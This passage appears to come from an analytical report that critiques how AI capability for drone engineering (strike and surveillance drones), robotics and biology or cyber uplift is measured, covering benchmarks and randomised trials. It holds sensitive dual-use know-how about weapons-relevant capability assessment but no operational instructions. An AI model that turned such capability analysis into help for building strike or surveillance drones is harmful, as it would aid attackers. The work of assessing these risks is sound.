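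*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity with other robots. Models controlled simulated and real machines by methods such as setting motor forces directly, writing a control program, or training a separate network to control the machine. The scores depended as much on the robot's body and the control method as on the model. In a pinball-like game, GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent network, although it did relatively poorly with the other methods. An assessor who tries only one method may therefore conclude that a model lacks a skill it would show with another method.

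Berman and colleagues also give an example of intermediate scores ranking models wrongly. With a simulated robot arm, Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than the older Opus 4.6 but completed more whole tasks, though still only 5.5 percent. Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and adjustments, so some of its extra grasps were repeat attempts.

### Why multiplying the scores fails

In separate simulation tests, Opus 5 flew a drone to an area without GPS, arriving within five metres about a third of the time, and hit a moving vehicle 47 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives about 16 percent, but this may not be a reliable estimate of success across a whole mission.

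That calculation is much too strict about navigation. The guidance test starts anywhere between 300 and 450 metres from the vehicle, so a drone that arrives 15 or 20 metres from its destination, as Opus 5's typically did, would probably be in just as good a position to begin. If every such arrival is good enough, the estimate returns to 47 percent. To score navigation for this mission, an assessor would have to count the flights that ended with the vehicle in view, which Anthropic had no reason to do.

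However, the calculation leaves out everything between arriving and having a marked target. If the software finds and marks the right vehicle half the time, the 47 percent falls to about 24 percent, and if it never does, to zero. Nobody has measured that step for these models in this simulator, and the search results from Park and colleagues can't substitute for that measurement because their models flew the drone by a different method.

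The 47 percent isn't a reliable figure for a finished drone either, because it includes launches from when the software was still under development. The final version may hit more often. The models also didn't have to produce one program that navigates and then guides. Each test began with a new brief, so neither score reflects the work of joining the two programs or the failures that joining them might cause. Applying the chain rule would require a guidance score from flights on which the same drone had already navigated to the area and found the vehicle.

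Including the payload score would be another mistake. Flying into a target and dropping something on it are alternative ways to attack, so multiplying their scores would give the chance that a drone manages both, when a mission needs only one.

### DroneBench

Holder tested earlier models on tasks closer to an engineering exam. His DroneBench is unrelated to Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs made for its joint study with Anthropic. The four tasks cover system identification, estimation, control and learned perception (training a network to steer by images). The model can write and run code but can't see the exact marking program. It has 15 to 30 attempts and gets partial credit for meeting the easier requirements and full credit for meeting all the requirements. In the control task, for example, full credit requires a design that still works when the drone's weight is 10 percent more or less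 than expected.

Claude models' success rate on these tasks rose from about 20 percent to 60 percent in three months, between the 4.5 and 4.6 generations. Holder had solved all four tasks, most of them in an hour or two. He would have expected models to succeed nearer 80 percent of the time on tasks of that length, based on the trend that the evaluation organisation METR has measured in how long a task AI models can complete. He suspects that models do worse here than in ordinary programming because companies keep most drone control code private, leaving less to train on.

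The 60 percent figure depends heavily on very few runs. The image task was expensive, so Holder ran it only once per model. If the four tasks count equally, one lucky or unlucky run on that task can move the total by up to 25 points. Opus 4.6 got full credit on it, with clear pictures and a ready-made program for generating training data.

Holder thinks that the models already had the knowledge they needed and mainly lacked coherence over long pieces of work. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least some of the time on every task, and the logs show that the 4.5 models knew most of the relevant ideas for estimation but made one or two serious mistakes that they didn't find. This is good evidence that the models were unreliable, but weaker evidence that the length of the work was the cause. Two of the tasks had a limit of seven and a half minutes, while the image task, which Opus 4.6 passed perfectly, allowed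 three hours. The comparison isn't decisive, because some of those three hours were spent waiting for the network to train.

Results from Berman and colleagues fit a slightly different explanation. On two simple control tasks, older and newer Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts, except that Mythos Preview made some stronger ones. The newer models improved much more on later attempts. Learning from a failed attempt is part of coherence, but a model can need to do it within a few minutes. Anthropic's guidance test also rewards this skill, since every launch wasted on a mistake lowers the score.

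Holder wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the next generation, Claude 5, did all four tasks easily. No later DroneBench results seem to be public, and Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 used different tasks, so they can't show whether he was right. Holder calls his benchmark in some sense the easiest possible version, and he concluded that models at the time probably couldn't design a drone controller from start to finish.

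### What the scores are a floor for

Anthropic considers its results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without the internet or a library of complete solutions, and no one studied the flight data in depth. Anthropic thinks a human partner with web access and real tests could correct most of the mistakes that held back the weaker models.

Better support can make a large difference. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) describes a system that checks AI-written drone missions in stages and gives the model feedback on what failed so that it can try again. In a simulated evaluation that included 20 navigation tasks, success rose from 55 to 95 percent. Anthropic's models already got feedback after each launch, so they might gain less from such a system.

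But the argument about missing help does not cover the difference between a simulator and the outdoors. A model that scores 80 percent in simulation could do better with a human partner and still fail most of the time on a real drone. The simulator is easier than reality in some ways and harder in others. Its simple graphics make a vehicle easier to recognise, but real drones can carry better cameras, and some fielded systems have a separate component for tracking the target. It would be safer to call the scores a floor only for what the models can do in this simulator.

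Anthropic agrees that nothing can replace hardware tests for engineering that has to work on a battlefield. It defends the simulations partly on the grounds that its investigators had already found people using models for this work, so the tests only have to show how fast capabilities are growing. It also says the tests separate strong models from weak ones. That is a good reason to trust the comparisons between models, but a test that ranks models correctly can still give a badly wrong estimate of how often their software would work.

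Even the ranking of models may change in real flight. Park and colleagues report that results on real drones broadly followed their simulations, though delays and hardware limits mattered more. But a small model they trained specifically for drones performed worse than all four frontier models in simulation and better than them on real drones.

The tested models are no longer the newest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated less than two weeks after the drone results, describes gains in coding and long professional tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that those models made "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". The September scores therefore probably understate what the best current models can do, though general progress did not predict the earlier drone rankings well.

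None of these tests measures uplift directly, and Anthropic and Holder have different expectations about it. Anthropic stresses that the expertise to write such software has been scarce and expensive, so a model that supplies it could enable many new groups to write it. Holder thinks the work is "simply… not that hard" and that a sufficiently motivated person could have done it in 2022. His own solutions took an hour or two, but he is an aerospace engineer, and a beginner might need weeks to learn what he already knew. The same simulator could help measure how much of that time a model saves if people with and without a model worked through the tests under the same limits on time and launches.

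## Benchmarks that compare separate skills with whole missions

Anthropic's simulator tests stop at separate scores. Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs released in July 2026, allows a comparison with a whole mission, because Andon Labs and Anthropic also had the best model attempt the full task on a real drone. Andon Labs split the task, finding and following a particular person in an office, into five sub-tasks:

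- Reconstruct means turning videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles.
- Localize means working out where the drone is on that map from what its camera sees.
- Navigate means planning a route between rooms and flying it, while checking the drone's position along the way.
- Detect means finding the right person in the video and drawing a box around them.
- Follow means using those boxes to keep the person in view at a steady distance.

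Known algorithms exist for all five sub-tasks, so a model mostly has to choose among them, adapt them to this office and get them to run in real time. Andon Labs reproduced each sub-task in software so that it could test models repeatedly without setting up a flight. It ran all the evaluations itself, and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark.

Eight of the 15 models were OpenAI's (two versions of GPT-4o, plus o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), five were Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4, 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8 and Claude Fable 5), and two were Google's (Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). To pass, a model had to match a baseline that Andon Labs' staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, had produced with the help of coding agents. A pass therefore shows that a model working alone did at least as well as people working with AI, but it doesn't measure uplift.

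Fable 5 did best. It passed the baseline on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where it got about 47 percent of the way to it. That figure is neither the share of maps that worked nor the share of each map that was correct, so it can't be multiplied with success rates from other stages.

On the real drone, Fable 5 was noticeably better than the baseline at detecting and following the person, but it could not fly from one room to another. Errors in its map carried over into localization and navigation. In one flight, it steered into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

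### Best runs and average runs

Fable 5 passed four of the five sub-tasks by matching the baseline at least once in ten simulated runs, but its average run matched the baseline on only three. Anthropic estimates that average runs trail best runs by about six months, because Fable 5's average run was roughly as good as earlier models' best runs at the start of 2026.

The size of that gap depends partly on how many runs the testers do. The best of ten runs will usually beat the best of three from the same model, and the best of a hundred would look further ahead still. The six-month gap is therefore specific to this benchmark and this number of runs.

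Whether a model's best run or its average run matters more depends on who is using it. Suppose the model matches the baseline on 3 runs in 10 for each of five sub-tasks, independently. Someone who takes its first answer to each sub-task has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting five good programs. Someone who can test each program and keep the best of ten has about an 87 percent chance. Best runs therefore better indicate what a patient builder could get out of the model, while average runs better indicate what it would do unsupervised.

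Models can do some of this checking themselves. In one run, Fable 5 built its own approximation of the Follow test and tried its program there before using up a submission. The approximation differed from the real test but still exposed some easy bugs. None of the five sub-tasks is specifically about checking one's own work, although it probably helps with all of them.

### Does passing every stage mean passing the mission?

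Anthropic argues that if a model can complete all five tasks, it can do the surveillance mission at least as well as Andon Labs' team did. The best evidence is that the team's own five programs, joined together, completed the mission.

But the team could adjust each program to suit the others while building them, and a model can pass five separate tests without making its programs work together. In the Localize test, for instance, the model gets video frames with known positions, so the score measures how well it locates the drone with good reference material. On a real flight, it may have to rely on its own imperfect map.

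A system can also match the baseline's score while making different mistakes. If the score averages errors over a whole floor, a map with slightly crooked walls everywhere can score the same as a map with a wall across the only doorway. The next program can cope with the crooked walls but not with the blocked doorway. A pass on Reconstruct would settle the matter only if the test measured what navigation needs, which is mainly that the map shows openings where the real walls have them.

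The inference also covers only slow flight on one floor plan with few people around. Within those limits, it seems reasonable to expect a model with five passes to complete the mission, perhaps after some repairs. It would be a mistake to record the mission as completed without flying it, or to rule it out because a model failed Reconstruct, since a drone might manage without a map made in advance.

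### Does one missing stage put the mission within reach?

Anthropic calls reconstruction "the missing piece", and its forecast that the whole mission will soon be within reach depends on reconstruction being the only piece missing. Fable 5's results support this assumption for detecting and following, where it beat the baseline in flights on the real drone as well as in simulation.

They give much less support for localization and navigation, because the bad map spoiled both and nobody could see whether they would have worked with a good one. If a drone never leaves the first room, nobody can see what would have gone wrong in the corridor. Andon Labs already has a working map from its own solution, so a direct test would be to give Fable 5 that map and see whether it reaches the next room.

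GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, was the first model to pass the whole benchmark, according to *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026). It did better than the AI-assisted human baseline on all five tasks. The sub-task scores had shown about two months earlier, in July, that only one obstacle was left, while a test of the whole mission would have recorded only a failure.

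However, Astra is a poor test of whether fixing one stage is enough, because OpenAI changed more than one thing. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a broad jump in spatial reasoning. OpenAI showed Astra's 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, and an OpenAI employee had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. A model that improves this much at spatial work has probably improved at localization and navigation too.

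If progress usually happens that way, Anthropic's forecast may be more reliable than the argument behind it, because a model that can complete the last stage tends to be better at everything, including whatever the list of stages left out. The forecast is less reliable when a team buys or borrows the one part its model can't produce, since the other parts don't improve.

Astra's five passes are separate results. Bloj's headline presents as fact the first of Anthropic's two inferences, that the model can operate a drone to watch people entirely by itself. An assessor would want to know whether Astra passed on its average run or only on its best run, and whether its five programs work together in the air.

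### MissionBench: good eyes and unfinished missions

Drone-Bench's comparison of separate skills with the whole mission is based on one model in one office, but MissionBench allows a comparison across many models. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general-purpose models with no special training for drones. The benchmark has 120 simulated missions, such as reading a licence plate, taking a closer look at a burning ship, leaving a package next to a tent or following a road. The model receives its latest camera images, chooses one movement at a time and must signal when it has finished.

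The main test used 30 of the missions, and each model flew them three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 34.8 percent, while most models completed less than 10 percent. People who flew with a keyboard completed 84.4 percent, and people who used the models' interface, with the same pictures and limited choice of movements, completed 70.0 percent.

On those figures, the models' interface accounts for about 14 points of the 50-point gap between the best model and a person with a keyboard. But only three people used the keyboard and two used the interface, so one unusually good pilot could account for much of the difference. The comparison on patrol missions is unreliable too, because there were only three of them. People using the models' interface completed 16.7 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 33.3 percent.

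To test whether visual perception explains mission success, Navaratnarajah and colleagues gave each model the first image from ten other missions and asked it to draw a box around the target and estimate its distance. They compared these results with mission progress, which for most missions is the share of the starting distance to the target that the drone had closed by the end.

| Model | Overlap of box with target (1 is perfect) | Typical distance error | Mission progress | Missions completed |
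|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 28 m | 73% | 34.8% |
| Gemini Robotics 1.6 | 0.66 | 61 m | 70% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 13 m | 59% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.53 | 44 m | 53% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.01 | 53 m | 54% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 72 m | 54% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 11 m | 19% | 3.3% |

Across all 22 models, mission progress had a correlation of 0.46 with the boxes and −0.32 with the distance errors, so models with larger errors tended to make less progress. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in progress that it accounts for, which is about 21 percent for the boxes and about 10 percent for the distance estimates. With only 22 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.74 for the boxes, and it could be zero for distance.

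The correlation for the boxes also depends heavily on a few models. It falls from 0.46 to about 0.21 without the three that completed the most missions. Five other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, drew boxes that hardly overlapped the target, and the correlation rises to about 0.70 without them.

Scores that close to zero look suspicious because Opus 4.6 judged distances better than any other model, which would be odd if it could not locate the target. One possible cause is that some models write box coordinates in a different order or on a different scale than the testers expected. Park and colleagues guard against this in their own benchmark, DroneCATS, by using the order that each model learned in training. If the same problem affected MissionBench, the published correlation understates how well visual perception predicts success.

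Navaratnarajah and colleagues conclude that perception is necessary but not sufficient, and is unlikely to be the main bottleneck. It does seem insufficient, since three of the six models with an overlap of 0.47 or more completed at most 10 percent of their missions. The claim about the bottleneck is less well supported, because the perception test uses the opening picture, which shows a distant target, while many missions depend on reading or recognising something at the end of the flight. When given blurrier pictures, Gemini 3 Flash made slightly more progress towards its targets but completed fewer missions (43 percent against 57). That experiment used only five easy missions, so it is weak evidence that perception matters most at the end of the flight, which the perception test doesn't cover.

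A stage score can be too strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within five metres of its target on 17.2 percent of flights but completed 34.8 percent of its missions. A drone can read a sign from eight or ten metres away, so the five-metre requirement was stricter than many of the missions needed.

Only three of the 30 missions ended in a physical action, such as landing or leaving a package. On these, the same model closed 86 percent of the distance on average but completed none.

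Scores also depend on how answers are marked. For missions that ask for information, another AI model judges whether the drone's report means the same as the correct answer. If the benchmark had required exactly the same words, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall success would have fallen from 34.8 to 19.1 percent. The lenient marking is clearly better here, since in human checks of 150 reports the AI judge never accepted a wrong one. But a gap between 35 percent on this benchmark and 19 percent on a stricter one could come from the marking alone, even if the flights were identical.

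Scores also vary a lot between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a standard deviation of 13.5 points over three runs, which is larger than the gap between the top three models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both completed less than 10 percent of their missions, but they failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 mostly wandered until it ran out of moves, while Gemini 3 Flash more often got near the target and then did the wrong thing. An assessor who saw only their completion rates would not know which skill to watch.

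### Knowing when to stop

DroneCATS, from September 2026, isolates the skill of declaring arrival in the right place, which is easy to overlook. To succeed, the model has to declare arrival inside a zone around its target, usually within five metres. In the first version of their results, Park and colleagues reported how often each model reached that zone, how often it declared arrival and how often it succeeded. Each model made 20 flights towards a still target that was visible from the start.

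| Model | Reached the zone | Declared arrival | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 75% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 75% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, reached the zone on 18 of its 20 flights, more than any frontier model, but succeeded on seven. On eight flights it declared arrival only at the wrong moment, and on five it never declared arrival. When it did declare arrival, it still had on average 63 percent of the starting distance to go. Qwen3.5-2B declared arrival, on average, when the drone was further from the target than at the start.

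If the stages were only detection, tracking, navigation and steering, Qwen3.5-9B would rank first in this table, even though GPT-5 succeeded almost twice as often. That list would also hide the easiest way to improve Qwen3.5-9B, which is to have something else decide when the drone should stop. A person watching the video can do this, and so can a simple distance rule if the drone can measure distance. Park and colleagues point out that earlier drone systems left this decision to an outside rule, which may be why the weakness didn't show in those systems' results. With that help, the 90 percent figure would be a better guide to the model's performance than the 35 percent figure.

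The six-stage list for a strike drone has this gap. A one-way drone doesn't have to announce its arrival, but someone or something must decide when to end the search and begin the final approach. Unless an operator makes that decision by marking the target, an assessor needs to score it separately, because neither a detection score nor a guidance score measures it.

DroneCATS doesn't end a flight when the model declares arrival, and one correct declaration is enough for success, however many wrong ones came before it. Park and colleagues reasonably didn't want to fail a drone that drifts into the zone a moment after declaring arrival, or whose view is briefly blocked. But the rule rewards a model that declares arrival constantly. In the revised results, which cover 160 flights per model, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 97 percent of the flights on which it reached the zone, the best rate of any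 model, but it also declared arrival an average of 39 times per flight. A delivery drone that did this would leave parcels in the wrong place. The share of declarations that were correct would be a useful second measure.

Park and colleagues compared flight results with ordinary non-flight tests of the same models. Scores on SysBench, which measures how well a model keeps to standing instructions, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the share of arrivals that a model turned into successes, but only 0.62 with how often it arrived. They suggest that declaring arrival is mostly a matter of following the rules of the task. That may well be true, but the comparison covers nine models, and one of them owes its top place to declaring arrival 39 times a flight. A small model that they had trained specifically on drone actions also doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the worst SysBench score but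 turned 96 percent of its arrivals into successes.

Some other skills help in isolation but hurt on the mission. DroneCATS lets models spend a turn thinking while the drone hovers. In one flight, a model noticed during such a pause that it was heading for the wrong car. But a moving target gets away in the meantime, and when Park and colleagues removed the option, average success on moving targets rose from 29 to 38 percent. Part of that gain may have come from the change in instructions, which now told a stuck model to move or turn instead.

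Time pressure can depend on the simulator. In a second simulator, each simulated second took about eleven real seconds, so the target hardly moved while a slow model was choosing an action. Qwen3.5-4B's overall success was 36 percent there and 6 percent in the main simulator. The specially trained small model, whose advantage is speed, fell from 31 to 18 percent. The comparison is rough because the second simulator had only 28 flights and different scenery, but a slow model's score shouldn't go into an assessment until someone has checked how fast simulated time ran relative to real time.

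The first and revised versions of DroneCATS also report different results for some models. GPT-5 succeeded on 15 percent of flights pursuing a visible moving target in the first version and on about 62 percent in the revised one. Park and colleagues had found that a busy computer could slow the control loop, and they repeated the affected flights. Other parts of the set-up also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the slowdown. Qwen3.5-9B was still weak in the revised version, succeeding on 13 of 40 approaches, but its usual fault was now to produce no output.

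Putting one model in charge of several drones also exposes failures that no test with one drone could reveal. On the turns when Qwen3.5-9B sent all four of its drones forward, it gave them identical directions 70 percent of the time, even though each had a different view. Success rates also changed when a model had to fly four drones instead of one. GPT-5's fell from 60 to 20 percent and Opus 5's from 35 percent to zero, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 65 to 80 percent. However, the tasks differed in more than the number of drones, because the four-drone task also required telling similar objects apart by reading a plate or sign.

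### What driving research adds

Research on self-driving cars has compared separate and whole-task scores for longer. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found a rank correlation of 0.90 between recorded and live scores, about twice MissionBench's 0.46. But that figure is based on only eight driving methods, so the true value could be as low as about 0.5.

The two studies also score different things. The recorded driving score measures the quality of a complete plan for where the car should go, which depends on everything from seeing the road to choosing a path. MissionBench's perception test measures only one of the skills a mission needs, so it isn't surprising that the driving score better predicts performance on its full task.

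Rank correlations also don't measure how well the systems perform. If every method did half as well live as on recordings, the ranking would be the same and the correlation would be perfect. The drop can be very large, as it was in the drone-following tests by Li and colleagues. A ranking can show an assessor which model is the most worrying, but not whether any of them can do the mission.

High correlations are easy to get when the models differ greatly in ability. In DroneCATS, IFEval, which tests how well models follow written instructions and involves no flying, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with overall flight success. The nine models ranged from ones that fit on a small computer to the best available, and almost any reasonable test would put them in roughly the same order. The correlation could be much weaker among models of similar strength, which are the ones an assessor needs help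 telling apart.

A low correlation can also mislead, by making a necessary skill look unimportant. The simulated car that Piazzoni and colleagues tested gained nothing from detection rates above about 75 percent. Across ten detectors that were all above that level, the correlation between detection and safety would have been close to zero, even though the car would still have crashed without a detector.

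For this reason, it is more informative to change one component by known amounts and keep the rest of the car the same, as Piazzoni and colleagues did, than to look at a correlation between models. The resulting curve shows how good the component has to be and when further improvement stops mattering. The same experiment on the office drone would start with Andon Labs' working map and add larger and larger errors until the drone could no longer get through the door.

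## Experiments with human participants

None of these benchmarks measures uplift, because none compares people who have AI with similar people who don't. Observing people who use AI isn't enough either, because their success may have other causes. In laboratory studies by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The model may have helped them, or determined people may both ask more questions and finish more tasks. If researchers assign AI access at random, both groups should be about equally determined, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

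The control group works without AI but always has some other tools, and the choice of tools affects how much AI appears to help. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials. Some gave their control groups only basic internet search, while others provided human experts or other software.

The researchers also described problems that drug trials rarely have. People in the control group can secretly use a chatbot at home. Participants know whether they have AI, so some of the effect may come from expecting it to help. Companies sometimes update a model during a trial without announcing it. Since nobody can recruit real attackers, students or professionals have to stand in for them.

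### Comparing people at each stage

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start of a project, but not necessarily by its third or fourth stage. Suppose 100 people without AI and 100 people with it try to build software for an unarmed search drone. Without AI, the 40 most skilled people get navigation working and move on to tracking, and 20 of them succeed at it. With AI, 40 less skilled people also get navigation working. The AI doesn't help with tracking, so 20 of the skilled people succeed as before, along with 8 of the less skilled.

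AI made no difference to anyone's tracking and helped 8 more people finish both stages. But among the people who reached tracking, the success rate was 50 percent without AI (20 of 40) and 35 percent with it (28 of 80), so an assessor might wrongly conclude that AI makes people worse at tracking.

Counting everyone who started avoids this mistake and gives rates of 20 and 28 percent. Comparing these rates fairly measures uplift on the two stages together, but not on tracking alone. To isolate tracking, the assessor can start every participant with the same working navigation program. A six-stage trial would need a prepared starting point for each stage that depends on an earlier one.

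### Two teams and a robot dog

The published experiment closest to drone work is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Eight Anthropic employees, none with extensive robotics experience, spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then wrote their own software to drive the robot, and finally tried to make it fetch the ball by itself.

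The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to bring the ball back by itself, though the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

| Task | Which team did better |
|---|---|
| Driving with the manufacturer's controller | Claude team, but without using Claude |
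| Connecting to the robot and its sensors | Claude team, by a wide margin |
| Writing a program to drive the robot | Other team was faster; Claude team's program was easier to use |
| Working out the robot's position | Other team was faster |
| Detecting the ball | Only the Claude team finished |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | Neither finished |

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed incorrect information they found online, rejected the easiest method and still hadn't connected by lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which probably made Claude's advantage look smaller than it was. The six-stage list for a strike drone has no stage for getting software to communicate with unfamiliar hardware, so a trial that followed the list closely could miss this kind of help.

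Claude also gave its team more ways to get distracted. They wrote about nine times as much code as the other team and tried several approaches at once. When working out the robot's position, they had a solution that was correct except that the coordinates were flipped. They abandoned it for a different method, which failed, and then went back and fixed the first one.

Two teams are enough to show that non-specialists with AI can get this far in a day, and to show where they get stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly defends small descriptive studies as a way to learn how uplift works, while accepting that larger studies would capture more.

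But with only two teams, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from Claude. The Claude team was faster with the manufacturer's controller only because it happened to get the one standalone controller, while the other team had to download a phone app. Other chance differences, such as one person's skill at reading manuals, would be harder to spot. Since no two teams perform identically, a team with a useless assistant would still have about an even chance of doing better.

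Having eight participants doesn't solve this, because teammates shared their work and setbacks. Anthropic reports a p-value of 0.0017 for its finding that the team without Claude expressed more negative emotion. A rank test comparing four people with four others can't produce a value that small, so Anthropic presumably counted many pieces of the same conversations as separate observations.

The participants all used Claude every day, and those who had to work without it during the experiment found this disorienting. Anthropic expects that people less familiar with AI would show a smaller difference.

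### The same tasks without the people

For the second *Project Fetch* report (June 2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the opening instructions and approved the model's commands. Over three trials, the model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds in total for the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not even connect to the robot by itself.

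Opus 4.7 still failed to bring back the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control. People driving the robot by hand had managed to bring the ball back with practice, because they could see it going off course and correct their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers later wrote a program that fetched the ball.

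These times measure capability, not uplift, because nobody compared people using Opus 4.7 with people working without it. An assessor can still infer a good deal about uplift on the four quick tasks, because the researcher contributed so little that most people with the same robot and laptop could probably get similar times. Anyone who would have struggled as the volunteers did would then save hours, while a roboticist who already knew how to connect to the robot might save only minutes.

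The result for the ball gives hardly any indication of uplift. A person and the model might succeed together even if each fails alone, or the person might do just as well without the model. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the task with more time and better supporting software, but only a trial with people could measure how much the models help someone else do it.

### Separate tasks and the whole sequence in a laboratory

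The closest randomised evidence on whether improving performance on separate stages improves performance on the whole task comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

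The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of the central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

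The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the sequence. None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in success at growing cells was significant (p = 0.025), but it would not have been if Hong and colleagues had corrected for testing four separate tasks.

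Help at one stage doesn't raise the number of people who complete the whole sequence if those it helps are stuck at another stage. With AI, 14 people produced the virus, compared with 9 without it, but only 4 of those 14 completed the whole sequence, compared with 5 of the 9. The other 10 in the AI group had presumably failed to assemble the DNA, since participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt the virus.

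Multiplying stage scores would have been misleading here. The success rates for DNA and virus production multiply to 2.2 percent without AI and 2.8 percent with it, which suggests a small gain from AI. But the group without AI finished at a higher rate than the group with it. Far more people also finished than the multiplied rates imply, probably because those who were good at one task tended to be good at the other.

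But so few participants finished that the direction of the difference means very little; two more finishers in the AI group would have reversed it. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

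Hong and colleagues got some more information by splitting four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, all except the final step in assembling DNA. After seeing the low completion rates, they also added a model that pooled all five tasks, and used it to estimate that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. It seems likely that AI helped people get further, but the trial leaves open whether more of them would eventually have finished.

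Even the sequence was not fully end to end. Participants received ready-made DNA for virus production instead of using the DNA they had assembled, so a small flaw at one stage couldn't spoil the next. In effect, the main outcome counted people who passed three tests, at least one of them with ideal inputs. The trial also left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory.

Novices have gained much more from AI on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Non-experts also gained much more when writing virus-recovery protocols.

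Applying the laboratory percentages to drones would be a mistake. Handling cells takes manual skill, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Most drone stages are software, which a model can write and test in a simulator within minutes, so AI may help more with them than it did in the laboratory. Airframe work is more like the laboratory work. The models tested were also chatbots from 2025, while current models can carry out long tasks themselves. The participants were novices, unlike the people in Anthropic's weapons-development cases. Those people may need less help with the basics and be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

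### RAND's cyber trial and the advice to measure bottlenecks

A cybersecurity trial also found that AI helped people more at the start of a task than at the end. AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave 157 people practice challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 and let half of them use AI. The challenges included three complete attack sequences, each made up of a series of questions.

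AI produced generally insignificant gains in how many people completed a sequence. On the easiest sequence, the completion rate rose by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue.

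Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that comparison leaves out everyone who didn't finish, so it has the same weakness as the tracking example. Refusals also affected the results, since half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least once. The cyber trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards on, which may be less than the same models could provide without them. The models in the laboratory trial, by contrast, had no safety classifiers.

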